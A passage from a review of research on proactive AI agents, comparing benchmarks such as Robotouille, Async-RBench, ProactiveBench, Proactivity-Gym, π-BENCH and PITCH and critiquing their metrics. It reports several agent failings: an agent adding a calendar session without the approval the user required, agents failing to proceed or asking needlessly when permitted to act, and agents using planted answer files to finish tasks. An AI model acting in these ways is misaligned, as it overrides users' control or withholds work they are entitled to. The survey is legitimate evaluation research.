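Engländer and colleagues checked this by having a model judge read the agents' reasoning and actions for three turns after each time they saw the answer. In the runs where GPT-OSS-120b and GLM-4.7 saw the answer but didn't use it, the judge found no case of the agent suspecting a trap. The agent said it preferred its own approach in at most 4.9 per cent of these runs. In more than 96 per cent of those on SWE-Bench Verified, it didn't mention the answer.

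Models ignore leaked answers less often when they reason for longer or receive a neutral question about what they have seen. Inattention explains both effects better than a trained habit of avoiding leaked answers, which wouldn't obviously weaken under either condition. A model with such a habit might still avoid the answers without comment, since written reasoning can leave out a model's real grounds. Inattention doesn't fully explain GPT-OSS-120b's behaviour on Terminal-Bench, because in 45 per cent of the ignored cases the model mentioned the file and then did nothing about it.

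A cautious agent could also do better than saying nothing by reading the script without running it, which would have counted as use, or by telling the user that somebody has left an answer in the folder. But the experiment can't measure an agent's judgement, because every planted file was helpful and an agent that opened everything would have scored best. A stronger test would mix helpful files with harmful and irrelevant ones.

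The results probably understate the difficulty of taking initiative. The answer would have completed the task these agents were given, whereas the travel assistant's discovery is unrelated to the emails it is sorting, so it should be even easier to ignore. However, the models date from 2025, and the effect of extra reasoning suggests that stronger models may ignore less.

### Planning around delays

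An agent can use everything it finds and still plan badly if it assumes nothing changes between its actions. *Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues, 2025) tests this in a simulated kitchen, where a good cook puts the burger on the stove first and cuts the lettuce while the burger cooks. One set of tasks has no delays, and the other includes delays for cooking, frying and boiling water. A run fails if it takes more than 1.5 times the minimum number of steps.

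GPT-4o, the best model tested, completed 47 per cent of the tasks that had no delays and 11 per cent of those that did. The tasks with delays are also generally longer and involve more equipment, so delays don't account for the whole difference. The most common mistake in the tasks with delays was breaking a kitchen rule, usually by trying to use a station that already held another item. These mistakes caused 53 per cent of the failures in those tasks, and the agent often recovered from them poorly.

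GPT-4o completed delayed tasks more often when it started the slow jobs first (16 per cent) than when it didn't (6 per cent). This is weak evidence that good ordering helps, because only 11 of the 100 runs succeeded and the runs with better ordering may have been better in other ways.

Newer results are higher, but agents still do worse on tasks with delays. *MemPlan* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 completed 63.6 per cent of tasks without delays and 24.7 per cent of tasks with them. The paper's own system reached 71.2 and 41.3 per cent. This system rebuilds the planning problem after each step, adding confirmed facts and dropping disproved guesses.

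*Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) reports an even larger improvement. Qwen3-235B completed 31 per cent of the delayed tasks with the ordinary reason-and-act cycle, and 72 and 82 per cent with two versions of a new planner. Runs in this study could take up to three times the minimum number of steps, so the scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. But all three results came from the same model, which suggests that much of the weakness lies in how the surrounding software organises planning.

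### News that arrives halfway through

Unlike a cook who knows that the burger will take time, the travel assistant doesn't know that the organiser is about to move the meeting. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the travel assistant's situation. In its 200 tasks, a main agent delegates parts of the work to other agents and keeps working while their reports come in. A report may overturn work the main agent has finished, repeat something it already knows or be out of date. In one task, an old price offer arrives after the agent has saved a newer agreement at $42, and the agent should leave the agreement unchanged.

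The benchmark scores each response out of 100, half for the outcome and half for the process, including making the necessary changes, keeping valid work and checking the result. Of the nine agents, Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest with 45.1 and Gemini 3 Flash scored lowest with 19.2. The average was 29.1 on the tasks most like the moved meeting, in which authoritative information arrives late.

The agents did use some of the news. Zeng and colleagues compared three agents' normal responses with those the same models produced without seeing the news. The responses without the news scored between 3.7 and 16.1, and the normal ones between 19.2 and 39.7. A program written with knowledge of the right response scored above 96, so the tasks were feasible.

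Zeng and colleagues told the same three agents to rebuild the remaining plan after every report, and the agents' scores rose by only 2.6 to 3.5 points. The instruction should have helped much more if the agents went wrong mainly because they didn't think to revise their plans. The agents may have revised their plans and still misjudged what the report affected. They may also have ignored the instruction, because the researchers don't report whether the agents actually rebuilt their plans. Some scores were low simply because the main agent finished before the report arrived.

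Agents can stop too soon even when their whole task is to wait. In *SentinelBench* (2026), by Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, users ask an agent to watch a simulated website for an event, such as a share price reaching $500. GPT-5.4 sometimes stopped watching even though it acknowledged that the event hadn't happened.

A better tool reduced the problem. GPT-5.4 completed 68 per cent of the tasks with a timer that let it sleep for a chosen period, and 75 per cent with a tool that monitored the page and woke it when a described condition seemed to be true. When the researchers stretched the tasks to as long as 40 minutes, it completed 56 per cent with the timer, at a median cost of $4.65 per task, and 69 per cent with the monitoring tool, at a median cost of $0.48. An assistant with such a tool could track the number of seats left on the earlier train without repeatedly waking the model to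 check.

Turn-taking in the harness also makes it harder for an agent to plan around outside events, because the model usually can't take in a new event until it has finished its current output. Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, built software that runs several linked copies of a model at once, so one can watch for events while another reasons. Qwen models used it to follow live video, play video games and monitor computer systems without any training for those tasks.

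### Does reasoning make agents hesitate?

The agents in *Read and Ignore* often mentioned an outstanding problem and then left it alone, so agents don't always fail to act because they miss the problem. One explanation, from Ding and colleagues, is that reasoning makes agents hesitate. They trained their own agent and also compared ready-made models under two prompts, one asking directly for actions and the other asking the model to write out its reasoning first. At each turn of a customer-service conversation, the model listed possible actions and marked which were ready to carry out.

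The timing score below is the share of proposed actions that came no later than a reference period in which they were ready. An error is an action marked ready that falls outside the reference annotations. Each cell gives the result without reasoning, then with it.

| Model | Timing score | Share marked ready | Error rate among ready actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.202 → 0.164 | 0.419 → 0.214 | 0.046 → 0.017 |
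| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.213 → 0.178 | 0.288 → 0.252 | 0.040 → 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.224 → 0.184 | 0.515 → 0.279 | 0.077 → 0.031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.212 → 0.214 | 0.297 → 0.314 | 0.053 → 0.048 |

Ding and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning "induces hesitation". With reasoning, GPT-5.1 marked half as many of its proposals ready, which fits this conclusion well, but Claude Sonnet 4's timing score and share of ready actions both rose slightly. The pattern also changes with the setting. In a second set of conversations, between mortgage advisers and their clients, reasoning again lowered GPT-5.1's timing score and slightly lowered Claude's, but raised Gemini's from 0.063 to 0.076.

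With reasoning, GPT-5.1 may have become more selective rather than more hesitant. Its error rate fell by almost two thirds, and its proposals matched the reference actions more closely. Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate of the tradeoff per 1,000 proposals. Without reasoning, GPT-5.1 marked about 400 correct actions and 19 wrong ones as ready. With reasoning, it marked about 210 correct and 4 wrong. It therefore avoided 15 or 16 errors but lost roughly 190 correct actions, which is worthwhile only if an error does about twelve times as much harm as a correct action does good.

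Hesitation is therefore a reasonable but unproven description of GPT-5.1's behaviour. If the model had been marking the same action ready on several turns in a row, some of the 190 were repeats and did the user no harm. The reference actions also came from a model that had read the whole conversation, including what the customer said later, so an agent that sensibly waited for the customer to confirm something could look late. The three commercial models date from 2025 and Qwen2.5 is older, so the comparison is a poor guide to the assistants of late 2026.

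Reasoning can also delay an agent just by taking time. In *Gaia2* (2026), by Froger, Andrews and colleagues, the clock of a simulated phone keeps running while the model thinks. One task is to message colleagues about who will order a cab, and to order one if nobody answers within three minutes. On such time-sensitive tasks, GPT-5 scored 5.2 per cent with minimal reasoning and 0 with high reasoning. Its score with high reasoning rose to 34.4 per cent when the researchers stopped counting the time it spent generating text, so it could often work out what to do, but not in time.

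Slowness can't explain the result for GPT-5.1, because Ding and colleagues measured timing in turns of conversation, not seconds. But slowness does complicate the obvious remedy for ignored discoveries, which is to have agents reason for longer. GPT-OSS-120b used far more of the planted answers when it did so, but a travel assistant may find the clash and still lose the seat because it took too long. Froger and colleagues suggest that agents should answer routine matters quickly and save long reasoning for difficult ones. To follow that advice, the assistant would have to recognise, before reasoning for long, that a short email about a meeting is a difficult matter.

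## Measuring whether and how far an agent should act

To score an agent's decision to speak up or stay silent, researchers need a standard for when it should speak up. Most use some version of the rule that an agent should act when the expected benefits outweigh the expected drawbacks. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz derived a threshold from this rule for LookOut, an experimental add-on to Microsoft Outlook.

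LookOut read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. Horvitz initially trained the classifier that made this estimate on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was higher, LookOut asked whether the user wanted help, and if it was higher still, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment. When a user ignored the question, LookOut made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

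### The threshold for acting

Horvitz gives a value to each of four outcomes, depending on whether the user needs help and whether the software acts. Suppose the assistant in the moved-meeting example is deciding whether to send a message about the clash, and that the outcomes have these invented values:

| | User needs the warning | User doesn't need it |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant sends a message | 8 | 8 |
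| Assistant stays silent | 0 | 10 |

A needed message saves the trip, though the user still has to rush to rebook. An unneeded one takes a little of the user's attention. If p is the probability that the user needs the warning, the expected values are:

E(act) = p × u(act, need) + (1 − p) × u(act, no need)

E(silent) = p × u(silent, need) + (1 − p) × u(silent, no need)

The gain from a needed message, G, is 8 − 0 = 8, and the loss from a false alarm, C, is 10 − 8 = 2. Setting the two expected values equal gives the same threshold formula as in the earlier train ticket calculation, p* = C / (G + C). Here p* is 0.2, so the assistant should send the message if the chance of need is above 20 per cent. At 30 per cent, sending the message has an expected value of 8 points, compared with 7 for silence. At 10 per cent, the expected value of silence rises to 9, so the assistant should not send the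 message.

The threshold depends on what the user is doing. If the user is giving a presentation and any interruption is worth 4 points less, G falls to 4 and C rises to 6, so the threshold rises to 0.6. A test that uses one threshold for all situations will count some good decisions as mistakes.

### Choosing how far to go

The same method can set intervention depth. Suppose the assistant could also change the non-refundable ticket without asking. These are the values of its options compared with staying silent:

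| Action | User needs it | User doesn't need it |
|---|---|---|
| Send a message | +8 | −2 |
| Change the ticket | +10 | −15 |

As worked out earlier, changing the ticket is better than staying silent when p is above 15/25, or 60 per cent. But the assistant can also send a message, which is worth 10p − 2 on average, while changing the ticket is worth 25p − 15. Changing the ticket is better than sending a message only when p is above 13/15, or about 87 per cent. An agent that compares each action only with doing nothing will too often do more than it should.

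Tang and colleagues extend this reasoning to any number of options. Each option's expected value is a straight line in p, and the agent should choose the option whose line is highest, provided it has permission. They also warn that the probability of need isn't enough on its own, because the help may be bad. Suppose the assistant's message contains the right help with probability q, and a wrong message loses 2 points whether or not the user needed something. The assistant should then send it only if p × q is above 0.2. If half its messages are wrong, it needs to be more than 40 per cent sure that the user needs help.

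The threshold also works only if the agent's probabilities are accurate. An assistant that estimates a 30 per cent chance of need when the true chance is 10 per cent will send the message and lose a point on average. Tang and colleagues recommend checking the probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome (1 if the user needed help, 0 if not). ProactiveBench and the newer tests described below score only an agent's actions, so when an agent speaks too often, they can't show whether it overestimates need or gives too little weight to the harm of interrupting.

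### ProactiveBench

ProactiveBench, which Lu and colleagues released in 2024 and published in 2025, was the first widely used test of how well a language model decides whether to offer help. The researchers recorded people's keyboard and mouse input, web browsing and use of development tools. A language model turned the logs into short descriptions of events, such as the user opening a new browser tab. The test set has 233 of these real events, and the training set has 6,790 events generated by language models.

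To find out which offers people would accept, the researchers had nine language models propose tasks for each event and kept five of the proposals. Three annotators marked each one "accept", "reject" or "reject all", with "reject all" meaning that the events didn't suggest any task the user might want done, and the majority vote became the label. The researchers used 1,640 of the 1,760 labelled entries to train a reward model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, to predict the annotators' decisions. On the other 120, its predictions matched the majority vote 92 per cent of the time.

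Untrained models were much worse judges. The published percentages imply that GPT-4o accepted 119 of the 120 entries, so it would have given an agent a high score whatever the agent did. It accepted every offer that people had rejected as unneeded, and all but one of the silences that people had rejected because the user needed help.

Every rejected proposal lowers precision, and the benchmark's false-alarm figure is one minus precision. Recall is the number of accepted proposals divided by the total of accepted proposals and times the agent stayed silent when the user needed help, so rejected proposals don't affect it. In the main text, Lu and colleagues describe recall as also including correct silences, but their formula leaves these out, and the published scores fit the formula.

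### What an agent that always acts would score

An agent that speaks at every event has a recall of 100 per cent, so its F1 is 2P / (1 + P), where P is its precision.

Judging by their scores, GPT-4o-mini made proposals at about 99 per cent of events, and the best model in the original paper, a version of Qwen2 7B that Lu and colleagues had fine-tuned, did so at about 98 per cent. GPT-4o-mini had a recall of 100 per cent but a precision of only 35 per cent, which gave it an F1 of 52 per cent. The fine-tuned model had a higher F1, 66 per cent, because the reward model accepted half of its proposals.

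In another experiment, Lu and colleagues let models make up to three proposals at once and counted the set as accepted if the reward model accepted any of them. GPT-4o-mini's F1 rose from 52 to 79 per cent, a much larger gain than either fine-tuned model got from training. ProactiveBench therefore seems to measure mainly whether a model can produce a proposal the user would accept, since the extra guesses didn't make the model better at deciding when to speak.

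The models rank differently on F1 and accuracy. Claude 3 Sonnet had the lowest F1 of the eight models (32 per cent) but the second-highest accuracy (52 per cent), because it stayed silent at about 70 per cent of events and the reward model rated most of those silences acceptable. GPT-4o had twice Claude 3 Sonnet's F1 but slightly lower accuracy.

Making a model more cautious can also make it miss more chances to help. When GPT-4o received the reward model's feedback on a draft before answering, its precision rose from 48 to 55 per cent, but its recall fell from 98 to 57 per cent. In examples of both kinds of error given by Lu and colleagues, GPT-4o stayed silent when a user who was connecting a payment service searched for a tutorial on authentication, and GPT-4o-mini offered a beginner's guide to a code editor to a user who had only opened it.

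### Proactivity-Gym

ProactiveBench stops once the reward model accepts or rejects a proposal, so it doesn't test whether the agent can do the work or what happens afterwards. In September 2026, Oh and colleagues introduced Proactivity-Gym, which follows an agent through ten scenarios, each lasting 7 to 10 simulated days. The scenarios contain 124 tasks in total and cover subjects such as research, travel, shopping and health. Some tasks appear only if the agent did something earlier, and sometimes the right decision is to do nothing.

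In one scenario, a shopper, Jordan, asks whether a monitor really costs £150. The agent should answer and also work out that Jordan's laptop needs a £10 cable. On Tuesday, it should come back to check the stock. Jordan has 20 minutes, too little for both a 10-minute review of the purchase and a 20-minute discussion of the warranty. The agent should handle the purchase, because orders close at noon, and postpone the warranty, which Jordan can add within 30 days. If Jordan buys the monitor and the price later falls to £135, the agent should prepare a claim for the £15 difference and ask before submitting it.

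Each scenario has three versions of the user, who want different amounts of control. In the shopping scenario, the Reviewer wants to approve the purchase plan before the agent saves it. The Planner lets the agent save the plan but not place the order, and the Operator also lets it spend the £160. Fixed rules decide whether the simulated user approves a request, and a language model writes only the reply, so a persuasive agent can't talk the user into giving extra permission.

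Oh and colleagues report four scores:

- **Capability**, out of 100, covers whether the agent found the relevant information and did correct, complete work. It ignores whether the agent had permission and whether the timing was right.
- **Allocation** is the percentage of runs in which the agent handled two competing tasks correctly. It must choose the urgent one and explicitly postpone the other.
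- **Depth match** is the percentage of tasks in which the agent went as far as the user wanted and no further.
- **Judged trust**, from 1 to 5, is the average rating from two model judges, who estimate how understandable, competent and reliable the user would find the agent, how much the user would like it, and how much faith the user would have in it.

The evaluation covered nine models, each in up to three harnesses, for a total of 23 combinations. Each combination ran 90 times with the model's reasoning switched off. The table averages each model's scores across its harnesses.

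| Model | Capability | Allocation (%) | Depth match (%) | Judged trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.1 | 51.7 | 52.4 | 4.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.0 | 16.7 | 50.5 | 3.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.7 | 17.8 | 51.4 | 3.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 45.6 | 10.8 | 46.8 | 3.62 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44.5 | 3.7 | 46.1 | 3.24 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 43.9 | 6.3 | 47.0 | 3.51 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 39.8 | 2.4 | 45.3 | 3.10 |
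| Gemma 4 12B | 22.4 | 0.9 | 38.9 | 2.87 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 20.5 | 0.2 | 42.1 | 1.85 |

Claude Opus 5 scores highest on all four measures, but it handled the competing tasks correctly in only about half of its runs and went as far as the user wanted in about half of the tasks.

The allocation scores are low mainly because agents rarely postponed the less urgent task explicitly. Across all combinations, they chose the right task to do first 44 per cent of the time but explicitly put off the other only 11 per cent of the time. An agent that reviewed Jordan's purchase and left the warranty for another day without saying so would score zero, even though Jordan might be happy with that. The score also depends on only ten decisions, one per scenario.

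Depth match differs surprisingly little between models. Qwen 3.5 2B has less than a third of Opus 5's capability, yet its depth match is only 10 points lower. An agent could probably get a fair score by always asking first, since many tasks require approval, and the agents did tend to ask first. When the user wanted them to go ahead, they made no valid attempt in 77 per cent of cases, and even Opus 5 made none in 46 per cent. A poor depth match in Proactivity-Gym therefore often means the agent was too cautious, whereas HALO's human annotators more often rejected help for going too far.

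### The effect of the harness

Changing the harness made a large difference to some scores, as these examples show:

| Model | Change of harness | Capability | Allocation (%) | Depth match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code to OpenClaw | 63 → 67 | 41 → 62 | 54 → 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code to OpenClaw | 53 → 57 | 14 → 19 | 51 → 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex to OpenClaw | 50 → 57 | 10 → 26 | 51 → 52 |
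| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex to OpenClaw | 40 → 51 | 6 → 16 | 48 → 46 |
| Gemma 4 12B | Claude Code to OpenClaw | 30 → 19 | 3 → 0 | 45 → 36 |

OpenClaw improved capability and allocation for all four commercial models but did little for depth match. For the five open-weight models, switching from Claude Code to OpenClaw lowered capability by 3.6 points on average, mostly because of Gemma 4 12B. OpenClaw is built for assistants that run continuously, which may make it easier for a strong model to schedule postponed work. Oh and colleagues didn't test which of its features mattered.

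In AgentTime, the model mattered far more than the harness, but here changing the harness improved Opus 5's allocation by 21 points. A proactivity score therefore applies to a specific combination of model and harness, and a company that uses the same model in different software can't assume it will get the same result.

More reasoning had a similar effect to a better harness. When the researchers raised GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning in Codex from none to the highest setting, capability rose from 50 to 59 and allocation from 10 to 17 per cent, but depth match rose only from 51 to 54 per cent. The ability to do a job seems largely separate from the ability to judge how much of it the user wants done.

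### One unapproved action

Oh and colleagues also asked 30 people how they would react to such agents. Most were students, and 26 had used agents before. They read 14 scenarios, including four logs of an agent's behaviour over a simulated week. At three points in each log, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they would trust the agent if they were the user.

In one log, the user is taking a language class and tells the agent to always get confirmation before adding a review session or a reminder. On day 2, the agent asks, gets approval and adds a session. On day 4, it adds another without asking and reports it afterwards. The session is useful, the time slot is free and nothing goes wrong.

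When an agent that had respected the user's wishes then ignored them, trust fell by 1.86 points on average, but it rose by only 1.27 when an agent returned to respecting them. In logs where the agent respected the user's wishes, ignored them and then respected them again, average trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants thought the last action was appropriate.

These averages also include agents that asked for approval after the user had told them not to. That can damage trust too. One participant said, "I stopped trusting it after it asked the user again twice".

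But people were much more forgiving of unnecessary questions than of unapproved actions. The researchers asked participants to choose between an agent that did complete work but ignored the user's wishes about approval, and one that respected those wishes but left something out. When the user had required approval, participants chose the agent that asked first 68 per cent of the time, despite its incomplete work. When the user had told the agent to go ahead alone, they chose the agent that did so only 15 per cent of the time, and otherwise preferred the one that asked an unnecessary question but did complete work.

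Depth match counts both mistakes equally, so users could trust two agents with the same score very differently if one asks too often and the other spends their money. The threshold rule avoids this problem by allowing a different penalty for each mistake.

The study also measured when participants wanted agents to work. Participants accepted correct help that competed with the user's current task only 27 per cent of the time. They accepted help prepared overnight 98 per cent of the time, even if they would have to correct it in the morning. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the immediate help could do real damage. In one case, it used up so much of the user's AI allowance that the user had to finish a job application without help. When a fairer comparison removed conflicts over resources and deadlines and required only ten minutes of review, 64 per cent still preferred overnight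 help.

All of this evidence comes from people who spent less than an hour imagining themselves as the user. Someone who relies on an agent for months may forgive unapproved calendar entries more easily, or stop noticing them.

### Can model judges measure trust?

People's trust drops sharply after one mistake, but Oh and colleagues found little sign that model judges estimating that trust lower their ratings to match. The judges gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 4.72 for understandability and 4.60 for competence, although it went as far as the user wanted in only about half the tasks. Across all runs, judged trust correlated at 0.70 with capability but only 0.23 with depth match. Oh and colleagues conclude that the judges base their trust ratings largely on how well the agent did the work.

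That conclusion is plausible, but the study doesn't compare people and models directly. The participants rated four logs written for the study, while the judges rated the agents' actual runs. Many mistakes in those runs were unnecessary questions or failures to go ahead, which people tolerate better than unapproved actions, so some of the judges' leniency may be accurate. The researchers could settle this by having the judges rate the same four logs.

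The judges also scored the agents differently from each other. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the work an average of 0.35 out of 1 for completeness and quality, almost twice Qwen 3.8-27B's 0.18. Gemini marked the agent as having chosen the right urgent task in 57 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Qwen.

They agreed on the overall allocation result in 90 per cent of runs, but this is less impressive than it sounds. Gemini passed 8 per cent of runs and Qwen 12.5 per cent, so two judges who passed runs at random at those rates would agree about 82 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

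κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is about 0.44, which is only moderate agreement. The judges agreed much more closely about which combinations were best. Their scores, averaged over each combination's runs, correlated at 0.99 for capability, 0.95 for allocation and 0.98 for trust. The rankings are therefore more reliable than the scores, and Opus 5's 51.7 per cent for allocation could have been quite different with other judges. But the judges could agree about trust and still be wrong, because both may overlook the same thing.

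Tang and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the instructions they give a model judge, compare its decisions with people's, and check whether using a different judge changes the result. ProactiveBench does well on the comparison with people, because Lu and colleagues trained its reward model on some human decisions and tested it against others.

Even a perfect imitation of those decisions would measure only acceptance, which can be high when help has no net benefit. Suppose the assistant warns 100 users about a moved meeting and 90 accept its offer to find another train, but 80 of the 100 would have noticed the clash anyway. With the values used above, the 20 who needed the warning gain 8 points each, and the 80 who didn't lose 2 points each. The gains and losses both total 160 points, so the net benefit is zero despite a 90 per cent acceptance rate.

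To avoid this mistake, Tang and colleagues define an agent's value by comparing it with silence or an existing system:

ΔV = (outcome with the agent − outcome without it) − (costs with the agent − costs without it)

The outcomes and drawbacks are averages over many users, and the drawbacks include interruptions, lost privacy and risk. Researchers must also decide how many interruptions are worth one saved trip. The scores in ProactiveBench and Proactivity-Gym measure whether an offer seems acceptable, whether the work is good, whether the agent kept to its instructions and whether a model predicts that the user will trust the agent. None of them measures ΔV. They all matter to users, but an agent can score well on any one of them and still be a nuisance.

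### Hidden needs across sessions

*π-BENCH* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures, more narrowly, whether an agent can work out the parts of a job that the user hasn't mentioned. It has five simulated users, including a pharmacist and a law trainee, who each work with the agent through 20 sessions. Most sessions begin with a vague request. Across the 100 tasks, the users have 524 hidden needs, such as a file format agreed in an earlier session.

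The agent can meet a hidden need without being told about it, or ask a question that brings it out. If it does neither, the user eventually supplies the information. The proactivity score is:

(needs met unprompted + needs drawn out by a question) / all hidden needs

A separate completeness score measures how much of the final work meets the requirements. GPT-5.4 scored 67.0 per cent for proactivity, the highest of nine models, and 65.6 for completeness. Kimi K2.5 was close on completeness (61.6) but scored only 43.1 for proactivity, because it could usually do the work once the user had explained everything.

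The proactivity score in *π-BENCH* has no penalty for unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked about everything could score well without knowing when to stay silent. GPT-5.4 also simulated the users and graded the open-ended work, which might favour its own results. However, human experts and other models disagreed with fewer than 4 per cent of the judgements they checked.

The most useful result comes from an experiment in which researchers removed the earlier sessions from groups of related tasks and tested three models on only the last task. On average, completeness fell by 2.5 points and proactivity by 9.5. GPT-5.4's proactivity fell from 78.5 to 64.9 per cent. An agent that seems to lack initiative may therefore have no record of what the user told it in earlier sessions.

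## Measuring when an agent acts

An agent can be right to act and still act at the wrong time. The simplest test of timing measures how far the agent acted from a single correct moment, but this can give good and bad timing the same score. Suppose that at 2:00 pm the organiser of the moved meeting suggests 9:30 as the new time, then confirms it at 3:00, and the earlier train fills up at 6:00. If a tester picks 3:00 as the correct moment, warnings at 2:30 and 3:30 have the same error. Yet the 3:30 warning is good, because the meeting time is confirmed and the train still has seats, whereas the 2:30 warning relies on a time the organiser might still change.

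An opportunity window fixes this by setting a start and an end for the correct answer, here three o'clock and six o'clock. The tester then has to decide who marks the window, how to score an agent that misses it, and what to do about an agent that never acts.

### How ProActor marks its windows

Ding and colleagues object that earlier tests accept only one moment as the right time to act, so they penalize an agent for acting sooner even when sooner was fine. For ProActor, their agent for customer-service and mortgage conversations, they had a language model mark the windows of time in which acting would be acceptable.

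The annotating model reads the whole conversation, including what people say later. For each turn, it lists the actions that might help, notes which details each action needs and whether the speakers have supplied them, and gives the action a status such as "pending" or "ready to trigger". The reference range of an action a, written R_a, is the set of turns at which the model marks it "ready to trigger".

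The customer-service data includes a log of what the human staff did, so Ding and colleagues could check these ranges against it. In 87 per cent of cases, the model had marked an action ready by the turn at which a person took it. The figure falls to 43 per cent if the range must open at least one turn earlier, and to 12 per cent if it must open at least four turns earlier. So for about half of the human actions that the ranges cover, the range opens only at the turn when the person acted, which leaves an agent little room to act earlier than the person and still be within the range.

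When the annotating model couldn't see later turns, its match with the log fell from 87 per cent to 79 per cent. It also missed 46 per cent of the times staff pulled up a customer's account, compared with 1 per cent when it could see the whole conversation.

Even with hindsight, 47 per cent of the ranges were for actions that the staff never took. Ding and colleagues call these ranges noise, but they say elsewhere that the log contains only some of the actions that would have been suitable. Some of the ranges may therefore mark real opportunities that the staff missed. The log alone isn't enough to distinguish these from mistakes, so the paper sets out a procedure in which people mark the earliest suitable turn and, if there is time, the whole window.

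### Three scores and four agents

At each turn t, the agent proposes some actions and marks some of them as ready. Ding and colleagues score its timing with three fractions:

Proactive timing = proposed actions with a turn τ in R_a such that τ ≥ t / all proposed actions

Fault trigger rate = actions marked ready that fall outside the reference range / all actions marked ready

Ready action rate = actions marked ready / all proposed actions

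A low ready action rate suggests a cautious agent. A high one combined with many faults suggests an agent that is too eager.

Suppose a customer asks about a late parcel and gives the order number at turn 4, and looking up the order is useful until turn 6. The reference range is therefore turns 4 to 6, and the annotating model lists the action only at those turns. Four agents each get one chance to propose the lookup and mark it ready. Three act at turns 2, 5 and 8, and the fourth never acts.

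| Agent acts at | Position | Proactive timing | Fault trigger rate | False ready rate (current turn only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 2 | Too early | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Turn 5 | In the window | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Turn 8 | Too late | 0 | Unclear | 1 |
| Never | Missed | 0/0 | 0/0 | 0/0 |

Under proactive timing, an action proposed at turn 2 gets full credit because turns 4, 5 and 6 all come later, even though the customer hasn't yet supplied the order number. The metric doesn't limit how early an agent can act, so an agent could propose every common action in its first reply and get credit for each one that later became appropriate. A separate score for whether an action's details match the reference would probably catch the missing order number, but it doesn't measure timing.

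The fault trigger rate doesn't count the early action as a fault either. The formula in the main text is ambiguous, since "outside the reference range" could mean outside it at the current turn or outside it at every turn. But the appendix defines faults as ready actions that "will not become valid", and the lookup becomes valid at turn 4. The appendix also defines a false ready rate, shown in the last column, which compares an action only with the reference for the current turn and so counts the lookup at turn 2 as an error.

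It is harder to tell how the agent at turn 8 is scored. By then the lookup will not become valid again, which suggests a fault, but another passage in the appendix describes faults as predictions of actions that don't exist in the reference. The published scores fit the second description better. In the customer-service results given earlier, GPT-5.1 without reasoning marked 42 per cent of its proposals ready and had a fault trigger rate of 4.6 per cent. If late actions were faults, nearly all of those ready actions would have been early or on time, and its proactive timing should have been at least 37 per cent. It was 20 per cent. Assuming all three averages cover the same turns, the fault rate must have left out many late actions. It therefore seems to measure whether an action belongs anywhere in the conversation, and to depend little on when the agent took it.

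### Does an agent lose marks for proposing nothing?

All the fractions are zero divided by zero for the agent that never acts, and Ding and colleagues give no rule for that case. If an empty turn scores zero for proactive timing, an agent loses marks for staying silent even when there was nothing to do. If empty turns don't count, an agent could make one safe proposal in a long conversation, miss all the other windows and still get a perfect score.

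Ding and colleagues recognise that an agent can appear accurate because it rarely acts. In the mortgage conversations, GPT-5.1 with reasoning had a fault rate of only 0.03 per cent, but it marked just 3 per cent of its proposals ready, which they treat as a failure to commit. To compare models, they rescale the three scores and average them into a timing index, in which a higher ready action rate counts as better. The index therefore penalises a hesitant agent whether or not there was a window to miss, and an agent that marks every proposal ready gets the best possible score on a third of the index.

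A better measure would score what the agent did in each window. *FLUID*, a benchmark for agents that guide people through tasks, does this with a score called Timely Correctness. Each window opens when the user finishes speaking or first shows a need, and closes when the help would no longer be useful. The score is an average over all necessary interventions. An intervention earns zero if the agent never made it or made it outside its window, so staying silent when help is needed lowers the score.

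*FLUID* also varies the score inside the window, because help is often worth more at some points than at others. Suppose the score falls steadily from 1 when the window opens to 0.5 just before it closes. An agent that meets one need immediately, meets another at the last moment and misses a third would average 0.5. Scoring only whether each action fell inside its window would give it 0.67. Timely Correctness doesn't count unnecessary interventions, so researchers would still need to report false alarms separately.

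### Asking the people who were in the chat

*When Should AI Chime In?*, published in October 2026, introduces PITCH, a benchmark based on asking the people in a conversation when they would have welcomed a piece of information that nobody offered. Neither a model nor an outside reader can tell this from a transcript.

The researchers had 89 people hold 35 typed chats in groups of two to four, either discussing a research topic or planning a trip or event. Afterwards, the participants wrote factual messages that could have helped, such as one about prices at seafood restaurants in Boston. Each group member then marked the best turn for a message and the range of acceptable turns, or said it shouldn't appear. They could change their answers after seeing everyone else's. This produced 1,091 judgements about 384 messages.

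The participants agreed on the best turn for only 30 per cent of the messages, but for 77 per cent, at least one turn was acceptable to everybody who placed the message. Some messages had several good moments far apart. One group placed a suggestion about snacks both where food first came up and where the conversation returned to it much later. A single window would have to include all the unrelated talk in between, so PITCH keeps each person's answer and accepts any of them.

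The researchers tested 15 models in 28 configurations. They gave each model the finished message, so it only had to choose when to post it. In the most realistic version, the model saw the chat one turn at a time and decided after each turn whether to post the message, with no chance to take it back. In another version, it could also see five turns ahead, and in the easiest version, it read the whole chat before choosing.

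| Who chose, and what they saw | On somebody's best turn (%) | In somebody's window (%) | In everybody's window (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, one turn at a time | 19.0 | 50.5 | 24.2 |
| Models, five turns ahead | 22.4 | 52.2 | 27.8 |
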